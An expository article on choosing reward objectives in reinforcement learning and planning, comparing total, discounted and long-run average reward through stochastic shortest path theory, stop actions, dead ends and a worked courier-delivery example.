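# Total reward or average reward: choosing the objective for an agent that has a task to finish

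## Tasks, rewards and the ways of adding rewards up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do from rewards. These are numbers that arrive after its actions, high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. Planning under uncertainty also uses rewards, but the planner already has a model of the world and works out the best behaviour from it. In both fields the agent collects many rewards, so its designer needs a rule that turns the whole sequence into one score. The usual rule is some form of addition, and the best behaviour can depend on which form the designer chooses. With the same rewards, the best-scoring behaviour may be to complete the task and stop under one form, but to carry on for ever without completing it under another.

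Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, kept the rewards fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. One of their test environments was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down safely. When they trained the agent on a discounted sum of rewards (a sum in which later rewards count for less), the lander came down smoothly and burned little fuel. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from that sum, the lander stayed in the air until the simulation ended the mission. Their explanation is that every landing, good or bad, brings one very large reward or penalty, which raises the variance, so the agent avoids landing. The experiment used only four random seeds, and few designers would choose a variance penalty for a landing task.

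### States, actions and policies

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain it with a robot that runs errands in an office. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example that the robot is in the hallway carrying the mail and no new mail is waiting. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving to the next room or handing over the mail. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A move might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was, while new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to states or actions. In one version, the robot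 receives 10 for every state in which no mail is waiting and it carries none, and loses 1 for every action except staying put.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In snakes and ladders, for example, where a counter goes next depends on its square and the throw, not on how it reached that square. The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because it applies to the description of the world rather than the world itself. Boutilier and colleagues consider the rule that mail must not lie undelivered for more than ten minutes. The robot's location and the presence of mail do not show whether that rule still holds, but a designer can add the waiting time to the state, which makes the set of states larger.

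A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A commuter who cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones is following a policy. Unlike a list of moves, a policy also covers the states the agent reaches when something goes wrong.

A goal state is a state in which the task counts as done, such as the letter being in the recipient's hands. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. An absorbing state need not be a goal, since a smashed vase stays smashed even if nobody wanted it broken, and a goal state need not be absorbing, since a tidy laboratory can become messy again. Modellers often make the goal absorbing and give no further reward there, so that an agent that reaches it has nothing more to gain or lose. A stop action is an action by which the agent itself ends the run, whether or not the task is done. An exam candidate who hands in the paper early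 has taken a stop action, even if half the questions are blank.

### Four sums

Write $r_t$ for the reward of the $t$-th action, $T$ for the number of actions in a run, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over everything that chance might do while the agent follows policy $\pi$. Total reward is the plain sum:

$$V_{\text{tot}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The total reward of a policy is the undiscounted sum of its rewards until the run ends, averaged over the possible runs. A reward of 10 counts as 10 whether it comes first or five-hundredth. If the run never ends, $T$ is infinite and the sum may be too. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that infinite totals cannot be compared. For example, an agent that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite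 total, although the second is doing better.

Discounted reward repairs this by shrinking later rewards with a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1:

$$V_{\gamma}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The sum is finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded. Discounting also favours speed. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with $\gamma=0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

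Discounting can also represent the chance that a run ends early. Suppose that after each step the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$, because the robot fails or somebody switches it off. The agent then collects the reward of step $t$ only if the run continues past the first $t-1$ steps, which has probability $\gamma^{\,t-1}$. The expected undiscounted total of the interrupted run therefore equals the discounted sum of the uninterrupted one. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this interpretation may misdescribe a run whose end depends on what the agent does, because $\gamma$ is the same in every state and for every action.

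Changing $\gamma$ can reverse an agent's choice. In an example from *Reward Tweaking* (2020), going left brings the same reward twice, while going right brings a smaller reward now and a larger one a step later. Going right has the larger total. It also has the larger discounted sum when $\gamma$ is above 1/3, but below 1/3 going left does. For runs of limited length, there is always a threshold for $\gamma$ above which a policy with the best discounted sum also has the best total, but a designer who does not know the threshold may set $\gamma$ too low.

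The long-run average reward, which the literature also calls the gain, divides by the number of steps and lets that number grow without bound:

$$g(\pi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right]$$

In words, this is the rate at which the agent earns once it has been running for a very long time. It stays finite where the total does not, and it ranks the agent that earns 2 per step above the agent that earns 1. (A companion quantity, the bias, measures what an agent gains or loses on the way to that steady rate.)

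The single-run average is the reward of one finite run divided by the number of actions in it:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Tang and colleagues include it among their rules under the name "mean". It needs slightly more bookkeeping than a sum, because updating a mean also requires knowing how many rewards it includes. A policy's score under this rule is the expected value of $\bar r$ over runs.

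People call both of the last two quantities "average reward per action", but they have different divisors. The long-run average divides by $n$, which keeps increasing whatever the agent does, while the single-run average divides by $T$, the number of actions the agent has taken when its run ends, which the policy can change. The two also treat chance differently. Suppose a job always gives a total reward of 10 and takes either one action or ten, with equal probability. The single-run averages are 10 and 1, so their expected value is 5.5. An agent that does the job repeatedly receives a reward of about 20 for every 11 actions, a long-run average of roughly 1.8.

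The office robot example illustrates all four sums on one stretch of behaviour. The robot stays put, picks up mail that has just arrived, moves twice, and delivers. It receives a reward of 10 at the start, when there is no mail, and another 10 after the delivery. Four of its five actions carry a penalty of 1 each. Boutilier and colleagues give the total as 16. With $\gamma=0.9$ the stretch contributes 12.2, which includes the penalty for one further action. Treated as a complete run, it has a single-run average of 16/5, or 3.2. Its long-run average is undetermined because it depends entirely on what the robot does afterwards.

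### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which a new run may start from the beginning. A game of chess is episodic, and so is a conversation with a chatbot, though Murphy notes that the length of a conversation can vary a good deal. A continuing task, such as keeping a building warm, has no terminal state. For continuing tasks, Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward.

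When an episodic task has a fixed number of steps, the total reward is a finite sum and causes no difficulty. A robot travelling to a goal is a harder case because the number of steps is finite but not known in advance. Boutilier and colleagues call this an indefinite-horizon problem. They treat it as an infinite run in which the goal is an absorbing state with no further rewards or costs, so the total stays bounded as long as the agent is certain to reach the goal. The same formulas can then cover episodic and continuing tasks. The zero rewards after the goal add nothing to the total, but they can change the average if they are counted as steps.

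Whether a task is episodic or continuing is partly the modeller's choice. Balancing a pole on a moving cart can be modelled as episodic if each fall ends an attempt, or as continuing if a mechanism sets the pole upright again and the task carries on. Similarly, delivering one parcel is an episodic task, but a driver who does the same work all day can be seen as part of a delivery service, which is a continuing one.

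### Who ends the run

In some set-ups, the environment ends the run when the agent reaches the goal. In others, the agent has a stop action that it can use anywhere, even where the task is not done. This difference changes which runs are possible, and so which runs each of the four sums is used to compare. If only reaching the goal ends the run, the agent can stop incurring penalties only by finishing the task, whereas a stop action also lets it quit before the task is done.

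*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends giving agents that navigate simulated buildings a dedicated "DONE" action, because an agent should not get credit for stumbling on its goal. Evaluators should judge the agent's position when it issues this action, not at a better moment earlier in the run. An agent fails if it walks through the right spot and keeps going, or if it stands on the right spot but never issues the action.

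*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (2019) reports tests of the same agents under both arrangements. At first the simulator declared success. In a further test the agent had up to 1,000 steps and succeeded only if it ended the run itself in the target room. Training a separate checker to decide when to end the run worked much better than adding "stop" to the agent's list of actions, which suggests that knowing when to stop is a different skill from knowing where to go. *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (2023) also uses a separate component for this decision, although Done is still one of the agent's six actions, along with moving ahead 25 centimetres, turning left or right, and looking up or down. The agent succeeds only if it chooses Done with the target object in view and less than 1.5 metres away.

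Newer agents still misjudge where to stop. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) analyses 18 failures, and in five of them the agent followed an essentially correct route but stopped in the wrong place. In all five, the agent had at least 380 elementary movements left, so a shortage of steps did not force it to stop.

A run can also end without the agent reaching the goal or choosing to stop. *360CityArena* (2026), a navigation test in a virtual city, ends a run when the agent exceeds 50 steps, repeats the same action 20 times without changing position, or moves away from the goal five times in a row. The last two limits depend directly on the agent's behaviour, so they do not fit the interpretation of $\gamma$ as a constant risk of interruption.

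### A courier with one parcel

For example, a courier might have a single parcel to deliver inside a large warehouse. The delivery takes five actions in a fixed order. Each action has a reward of −1, and the fifth earns an additional 10, so the rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1, +9. If the courier delivers the parcel and then stops, the total reward is 5. At any point before the delivery, the courier can also take two other actions, neither of which moves the parcel.

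| Action | Reward | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the first four delivery actions | −1 | One stage further |
| Fifth delivery action | −1 + 10 = 9 | Parcel delivered (goal) |
| Wait | 0 | Same as before |
| Sort shelves | $s$ | Same as before |

The value of $s$ can be negative if sorting is a nuisance, zero if nobody cares, or positive if the warehouse pays for tidy shelves. Because waiting and sorting leave the state unchanged, the courier can repeat them any number of times. A run that ends in a delivery after $w$ waits and $k$ rounds of sorting has a total reward of $5+ks$ and contains $5+w+k$ actions. If the courier only waits or sorts, it never delivers, and the run goes on for ever unless something else ends it.

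In the basic version, the state "parcel delivered" is absorbing and gives no further reward, so delivery ends the run. A variant adds a stop action, which is available in every state, gives no reward, and does not count towards the number of actions. A courier who stops after two delivery actions has a total of −2 and a single-run average of −1. One who stops before doing anything has a total of 0 and no single-run average, because there are no actions to divide by.

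## Total reward with a stop at the goal

A short argument supports total reward as the objective for a task that has an end. Suppose some policy is certain to reach the goal, the agent receives a positive reward for reaching it and nothing afterwards, and the agent's total reward falls without limit if it never gets there. A policy that is certain to finish then has a finite expected total, while one that might never finish has an expected total of minus infinity, because even a small chance of an unlimited loss outweighs any finite gain. The policy with the highest expected total is therefore one that is certain to finish.

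The courier meets all four premises if waiting and sorting carry a reward of −1, like the delivery actions. Delivering straight away totals 5, every detour subtracts 1, and a courier that never delivers loses 1 per step forever. Without the prize for the fifth delivery action, delivering would total −5, and the courier would still do it because everything else is worse. The prize matters once the agent has some other way to stop losing reward, such as a stop action or a wait with a reward of 0.

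This result depends on the courier earning nothing after the delivery. If it kept earning 1 per step, its total would be infinite whether it delivered at once or after a thousand waits.

The last premise requires more than the absence of negative costs, which is all that Boutilier and colleagues require when they describe planning towards a goal. Their condition keeps the total from growing without bound, but it allows actions that cost nothing, which an agent can repeat for ever without penalty.

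### The stochastic shortest path model

In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis turned this argument into a theorem. An ordinary shortest path problem asks for the shortest route through a network to a fixed destination. In the stochastic version, the outcome of each action is partly random, and the agent tries to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. The problem goes back to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target as quickly as possible. They made the destination fixed by treating the positions of pursuer and target together as one state.

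This literature counts costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal state with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The goal state is absorbing and costs nothing.
- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

If the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is then an optimal policy that is proper. Earlier theory mostly required costs to be all non-negative or all non-positive. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow a mixture, which is needed for a task with both a prize and running costs (the courier's fifth delivery action has a cost of −9). Their second and third assumptions are still standard. For example, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses both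 and also requires every cost to be strictly positive.

The proof, in outline, starts from any proper policy $\pi$ and improves it. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward of $\pi$ from state $s$. These totals are finite, because the chance that a proper policy is still running shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. Now build a second policy, $\pi'$, that picks in each state the action with the highest value of

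$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s'),$$

which is the reward of the action plus what $\pi$ would go on to collect. Taking one step with $\pi'$ and then returning to $\pi$ is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same holds for two steps, and for any number $t$:

$$V_\pi(s)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_k\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[V_\pi(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ actions. The last term always lies between the lowest and the highest of finitely many finite totals. So the rewards that $\pi'$ collects cannot sink to minus infinity from any state. An improper policy would do exactly that from at least one state, by the third assumption, so $\pi'$ must be proper. As $t$ grows, the run has almost certainly ended, the last term vanishes, and what remains is that $\pi'$ has at least as high a total as $\pi$.

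Repeating the procedure gives one proper policy after another, each at least as good as the one before. With finitely many policies the improvements run out, and at that point the totals satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

Under this equation, a state's value is the reward of the best action plus the value of the state it leads to. The states before the courier's five delivery actions have values of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each of the first four actions has a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose value is 1 higher. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that under their assumptions the equation has only one solution, so a planner that solves it finds the correct totals.

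Discounting would undermine the third assumption. In one of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's examples, an agent can go to the goal at a cost of 2 or stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, staying for ever costs infinitely much, so the agent leaves. With a discount factor $\gamma$, staying for ever costs $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 2 whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.5. If leaving cost 50, the agent would stay for any $\gamma$ below 0.98. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) gives this as a reason to avoid discounting in goal-directed planning, since endless cycling can cost less than the best policy that is sure to reach the goal.

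### Which loops are harmless

Checking the assumption about improper policies would be a lot of work, because it has to hold for every one of them. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, replace it with a condition on loops. On a road map, a shortest route exists if the destination is reachable and no round trip has a negative length. A loop is harder to define when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the same action may lead back one time and elsewhere another time.

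A transition cycle assigns each action a non-negative amount of use, $x(a)$, so that on average the agent leaves every state as often as it enters it and never reaches the goal. The cost of the cycle is the sum of $c(a)\,x(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$.

For example, suppose the warehouse has a machine with a lever. Each pull gives a reward of −1 and releases a coupon with probability one half. Collecting the coupon gives a reward of 1.5 and resets the machine. A courier who gets a coupon on the first pull gains 0.5. But a coupon takes two pulls on average, so the transition cycle consists of two pulls and one collection, and it loses 0.5. An action that might reach the goal cannot belong to a transition cycle, because each time the agent takes it, some of the probability moves to the goal and does not return.

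Guillot and Stauffer prove that an optimal proper policy exists if there is a path to the goal from every state and no transition cycle has a negative cost. They count how often, on average, a proper policy uses each action. These counts always split into a mixture of simple proper policies, which choose one fixed action in each state, plus a transition cycle. Because no cycle has a negative cost, removing this one doesn't raise the total cost, and the best of the simple policies does at least as well as the mixture.

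For the courier, waiting and sorting are both transition cycles, with net rewards of 0 and $s$. The condition therefore holds as long as $s$ is not positive. (If it is positive, sorting is a positive loop and the total has no upper limit.)

This condition permits loops with zero total reward, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's third assumption excludes. Guillot and Stauffer can allow them because they compare only proper policies. They show that a best policy exists among those that finish, but an agent that simply maximises its total reward may choose a policy that doesn't finish.

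### Free waiting

In the basic version of the courier's task, waiting has a reward of 0, so the total is 5 whether the courier delivers now or after a thousand waits. Waiting leaves the courier in a state whose value is still 5, so waiting and delivering are both optimal at every step according to the Bellman equation. But a courier that always waits never delivers, and its total is 0.

Delay reduces the total reward only if it never ends. Suppose the courier chooses with equal probability between the next delivery action, waiting and sorting, where waiting and sorting both have a reward of 0. Each stage then takes three actions on average, so the delivery takes an average of 15 actions instead of 5. The total reward is still 5, which is optimal.

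In their introduction, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis mention problems of this type, in which every action has zero cost except the stopping action. Never stopping is not optimal, but its cost is finite, so their third assumption fails. They warn that this "seemingly small relaxation" of the assumption invalidates their results.

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, reduce the difficulty to a single state with two actions, staying and leaving. If staying has a reward of 0 and leaving has a reward of 5, the Bellman equation becomes

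$$V=\max(V,\,5).$$

Every number from 5 upwards solves the equation. A planner that starts with an estimate of 8 will never correct it, because staying appears to be worth 8 and leaving only 5, so the agent will choose to stay. A planner that starts at 5 or below reaches the correct value, but staying and leaving are then tied, and it must break the tie in favour of leaving. Guillot and Stauffer give a related warning about improving a policy step by step. Switching to actions that are only as good as the old ones can turn a policy that finishes into one that does not, so the planner should change an action only when the new one is strictly better.

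Waiting can also be strictly better than finishing. If the courier's prize were 4 instead of 10, delivering would give a total reward of −1, and waiting forever would give 0. The courier would then have no reason to deliver, even with perfect estimates and a sensible rule for ties.

The usual remedy is a cost per step. If each wait costs 0.1, a delivery after $w$ waits totals $5-0.1w$, and only immediate delivery is optimal. The single-state equation becomes $V=\max(V-0.1,\,5)$. Its only solution is $V=5$, and an initial estimate of 8 reaches it after 30 rounds of updating. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) assumes a positive minimum cost for every action for this reason, and notes that zero-cost actions may be unrealistic because most actions take some time.

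The penalty has to apply to waiting as well as to acting. The office robot described earlier lost 1 for every action except staying put, which is a natural way to account for effort or battery power but lets the robot wait without penalty.

Step costs can also change which way of finishing is best. Adding a cost $\delta$ to every step lowers a policy's total by $\delta$ times its expected number of steps. Suppose the usual delivery takes five steps and totals 5, while a second route takes three steps and totals 4.5. The courier switches to the shorter route once $\delta$ exceeds 0.25. Bertsekas and Yu avoid this by letting $\delta$ shrink towards zero, so that the added cost still separates proper from improper policies but does not change which proper policy is best. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) extends the method to infinitely many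 states. A policy can then be certain to arrive and still need an infinite number of steps on average, so Bertsekas counts a policy as proper only if its expected number of steps is finite.

An agent with infinitely many actions to choose from can postpone finishing in another way. In the "blackmailer's problem", which Bertsekas and Yu cite as a classic, the blackmailer demands an amount $u$ between 0 and 1. The victim pays, and then with probability $u^2$ refuses to pay ever again. Repeating the same demand earns an expected total of $1/u$, so demanding 0.1 each time earns 10 and demanding 0.01 earns 100. Every such policy is certain to end, but none is best because a smaller demand always earns more. A cost per step helps here too. If each demand costs 0.05, the best repeated demand is 0.1, with an expected net total of 5.

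### Free stopping

A stop action gives the agent another way to avoid costs. Suppose a lock opens with probability $p$ at each try. A try costs 1, and opening the lock pays 10 and ends the run. If $V$ is the total from trying until the lock opens, then

$$V=-1+10p+(1-p)V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=10-\frac{1}{p}.$$

The agent needs $1/p$ tries on average, and each try reduces its total reward by 1. If it can also stop at any time for a reward of 0, it should try only when $V$ is positive.

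| Chance per try | Average number of tries | Total from trying until it opens | Best choice with a free stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | Try |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | Try |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | Either |
| 0.05 | 20 | −10 | Stop at once |

At $p=0.05$ the agent does not try a few times and then stop. A failed try does not change the lock, and the penalty for past tries is the same whatever the agent does next, so if stopping is better after ten failures, it was already better before the first try.

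Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If opening the lock is really worth 10 to somebody, that does not justify an average of 20 tries, and the agent is right to stop. If the agent must open the lock, perhaps because there is medicine behind it, the reward does not describe the task properly.

One remedy is to allow stopping only in goal states. The agent at $p=0.05$ then has to choose between a total of −10 and an endless run. This works only if the endless run has a total below −10. If waiting has zero reward, the agent can wait forever for a total of 0, which has the same effect as quitting. A designer who removes the stop action outside goal states therefore also has to give waiting a negative reward.

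The other remedy is a larger prize, which must be more than 20 at $p=0.05$. In general, the prize must exceed the expected remaining penalty in every state where the agent could stop, not just at the start. If the lock jams after a few tries and $p$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, an agent that was right to begin for a prize of 10 will now quit. A designer who does not know how hard the task can become might choose a very large prize to be safe, but with a prize of 1,000, the agent keeps trying even at $p=0.002$, where it needs 500 tries on average.

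### Dead ends

A reward for reaching the goal, however large, doesn't help once the goal is unreachable. Suppose the key can snap in the lock, after which the agent can never open it. If every step carries a penalty and there is no stop action, the agent's total reward then falls to minus infinity. When every policy carries some risk of snapping the key, every policy has an expected total of minus infinity. The step penalty solved the problem of waiting, but here it gives a careful policy and a reckless one the same expected total.

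Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. If the agent can avoid all dead ends from its starting state, little changes, because policies that risk one have infinite cost and are ruled out. If it can't, the designer has to decide how bad failure is.

For some tasks, failure causes only a limited loss, so the designer can set a finite penalty $D$ for it. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with a ticket for a concert in another city that same day. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not, but missing the concert costs no more than the ticket was worth.

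Charging $D$ only in dead ends can make a state with some chance of reaching the goal look worse than a state with none. For example, if $D=10$ and a state's only action costs 1.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise, the expected cost is $1.1+0.9\times10=10.1$, which is more than the 10 charged in a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of $D$. They show that this is equivalent to adding an action that costs $D$ and leads to the goal state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. But giving up then counts as reaching the goal, so the existence of an optimal proper policy guarantees only that the run ends, not that the agent reaches the original goal.

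The size of $D$ also determines how much risk the agent accepts. In another of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a second costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. With $D=4$ the second action has an expected cost of $1+0.5\times4=3$, so the two are tied, although the first succeeds twice as often. The agent prefers the first action if $D$ is above 4 and the second if it is below.

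For other tasks, no finite penalty for failure seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where failure may mean death. For such tasks, they rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. They compute the cost only from runs that succeed.

The planner first finds the highest possible probability of success from each state and discards every action that would lower it. Among the remaining actions, it then finds the policy with the highest expected total reward, using transition probabilities that assume success. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a 0.9 chance of success or to one with a 0.3 chance. The overall chance is 0.6, and three quarters of the successful runs pass through the first state, so the planner gives that state a weight of 0.75. The adjusted probabilities leave no dead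 ends, so the standard theory applies again.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty $D$ leads to the same optimal policies as putting success first. They know of no principled way to find that threshold in advance, but $D=500$ was always enough on their test problems, which came from two standard planning domains. Solving the version with the finite penalty was also at least ten times faster.

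An agent that puts success first will accept a cost of 10,000 instead of 10 to raise its chance of success from 0.990 to 0.991. That may be reasonable when lives are at stake, but hardly when delivering a parcel. The rule also ignores the costs of failed runs, which is debatable. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative that still maximises the probability of success first, but then includes the costs of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable and a giving-up action ends the run. The two rules can lead to different choices when an attempt costs little if it succeeds but is slow and costly if it fails.

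### Paying only for the completed run

So far, a task has counted as finished when the agent reaches a particular state. Some tasks also depend on what happened along the way, such as serving every request for coffee or closing every door after opening it. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, write such conditions in a formal language for finite sequences of events. For each condition, they add to the state a small memory that tracks whether the run so far satisfies it, just as the earlier example added the mail's waiting time.

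In their basic version, the agent receives the reward for a condition after every step at which the run so far satisfies it. This can go badly wrong for a task that needs doing only once. The condition "the parcel has been delivered at some point" stays true after the delivery, so a courier that does nothing afterwards collects another 10 at every step.

Brafman and colleagues also give a version that pays only for the complete run, which takes five changes to the model:

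1. Add a stop action.
2. Add a flag called "done" to the state.
3. Allow no further action once the flag is set.
4. Let the stop action set the flag and do nothing else.
5. Change each reward condition to "done, and the original condition holds".

The courier now receives its prize of 10 when it stops, provided it has delivered the parcel. If it delivers and stops, its total reward is 5, as before. If it delivers but never stops, its total is −5, because it has done the work but never receives the prize.

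Several conditions must now hold at the same time. If the courier earns one reward for delivering the parcel and another for leaving the door closed, it gets the second only if the door is closed when it stops. Under the basic version, it could collect that reward while the door was closed and then leave the door open.

The construction ensures that the agent earns nothing after it stops, but the designer still has to check the other premises. Waiting before the stop action doesn't reduce the total reward unless the designer penalizes it, so an agent that has finished its work can put off stopping forever. The agent can also stop too early, and the wording of the conditions may reward it for doing so. Brafman and colleagues use three conditions as running examples: every coffee request eventually leads to coffee, the robot closes every door immediately after opening it, and the robot enters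 a restricted area only with permission. A robot that stops at once, before anyone has asked for coffee, satisfies all three and collects every reward. To get any work out of it, the designer has to add a condition that requires something to happen, such as the delivery of a parcel.

Learning is also harder when the reward comes only at the end. Brafman and colleagues point out that it arrives as a "surprise" when the agent chooses to stop, with no earlier sign of whether the run was going well. They suggest monitoring the conditions during the run and giving part of the reward early, to guide the agent towards the full reward.

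## Long-run average reward and tasks that are done once

A courier who delivers the parcel and stops has a total reward of 5. That averages 0.5 per step over 10 steps and 0.005 over 1,000 steps, and the average approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. The same would be true of a reward of a million, or any other finite amount. The long-run average reward, or gain, is therefore unaffected by rewards that occur only finitely often, including the reward for a task the agent does once.

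Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, write the gain in a form that makes this visible:

$$g(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run fraction of time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $r_\pi(s)$ is its expected reward there. A state that the agent visits a few times and then never again has zero weight. If the courier delivers, all five stages of the delivery have zero weight, and only the goal state, where the reward is zero, has any weight.

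Delivering the parcel therefore has a gain of 0, the same as waiting forever. If sorting shelves gives a reward of $s=0.5$, sorting forever has a gain of 0.5, so an agent that maximises its gain will sort shelves and leave the parcel where it is. Without the sorting, the criterion ranks doing the task and not doing it equally.

A penalty per step solves the problem of free waiting under total reward, but only part of it under average reward. If each wait has a reward of −1, waiting forever has a gain of −1, so the agent has to deliver at some point. However, a courier that waits a million times first still has a gain of 0, the same as one that delivers immediately, even though its total reward is almost minus a million.

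### Gain and bias

Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, describes this limitation for goal-seeking agents. Several policies may all reach an absorbing goal, some at much greater cost than others, and they all have the same gain. Mahadevan's remedy is to choose among them by their bias, which adds up how far the rewards exceed the long-run average:

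$$h(\pi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(r_t-g(\pi)\bigr)\right]$$

(If the agent settles into a repeating cycle, this sum can oscillate for ever, and the bias is then the average around which it oscillates.)

An example from Mahadevan has two states. In the first, the agent can take a cautious action or a bold one. The cautious action gives a reward of 5 and leaves the agent in the same state half the time. The bold action gives 10 and always moves it to the second state, where it receives −1 on every step from then on. Both policies therefore have a gain of −1. The bias is found by subtracting this gain from every reward, which makes each reward in the second state 0. The cautious action then gives 6 each time and is taken twice on average, so its policy has a bias of 12. The bold action gives 11 and is taken once, so its policy has a bias of 11.

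The two policies have the same gain, but their expected totals differ. After 100 steps, the expected total is −88 for the cautious agent and −89 for the bold one, and the gap of 1 remains however long they run. Total reward cannot rank the two policies over an endless run either, because both totals are minus infinity.

If the agent ends in a goal state that pays nothing, its gain is 0, there is nothing to subtract, and the bias equals the total reward. For the courier, with free waiting and sorting at 0.5, the figures are:

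| Behaviour | Total reward | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait 1,000 times, then deliver | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort 1,000 times, then deliver | 505 | 0 | 505 |
| Sort for ever | Infinite | 0.5 | 0 |

Choosing by bias makes the courier deliver if it can't sort. If it can sort, choosing by bias doesn't help, because bias only separates policies of equal gain, and sorting forever has a higher gain than delivering.

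Prompt and late delivery also have the same bias when waiting is free. For such cases, Dewanto and Gallagher describe a sequence of criteria, starting with gain and then bias, in which each criterion breaks the ties left by the previous one. The criteria come from comparing discounted rewards as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Let $V_\gamma$ be the discounted reward for delivering at once. After $w$ waits, the discounted reward is $\gamma^w V_\gamma$. The difference, $(1-\gamma^w)V_\gamma$, shrinks to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is why the two policies have the same bias. Dividing the difference by $1-\gamma$ before taking the limit gives $5w$, so earlier delivery is better under the third criterion.

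A policy that has the highest discounted reward for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1 satisfies all of these criteria and is called Blackwell optimal. For the courier without sorting, "close enough" means above about 0.74. Below that value, the discounted prize is too small to justify the first four actions, so the courier waits forever. Dewanto and Gallagher warn against setting $\gamma$ extremely close to 1, because computers have limited precision and rounding can erase the small differences that the finer criteria rely on.

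Finding a policy with the best bias also takes more work than finding one with the best gain. Mahadevan points out that it requires solving at least two nested equations, and that earlier learning algorithms for average reward did not guarantee finding such a policy. Mahadevan's algorithm learns a model of the environment and solves both equations. In a test on controlling admission to a queue, it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only gain.

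### The petrol station

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that, for some tasks, no choice of rewards avoids the problem if each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car is either on the road or at the station. From the road it can keep driving or turn off to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. These moves are deterministic, and the designer may know everything about the environment in advance.

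Suppose some assignment of rewards made every gain-maximising policy visit the station exactly once. Under such a policy, the car drives for a while, turns off, comes back, and then drives for ever. The visit takes two actions, which do not affect the long-run average, so the policy's gain is the reward for one step of driving. A policy that never turns off has the same gain, so it is also gain-maximising. This contradicts the assumption, because that policy never visits the station.

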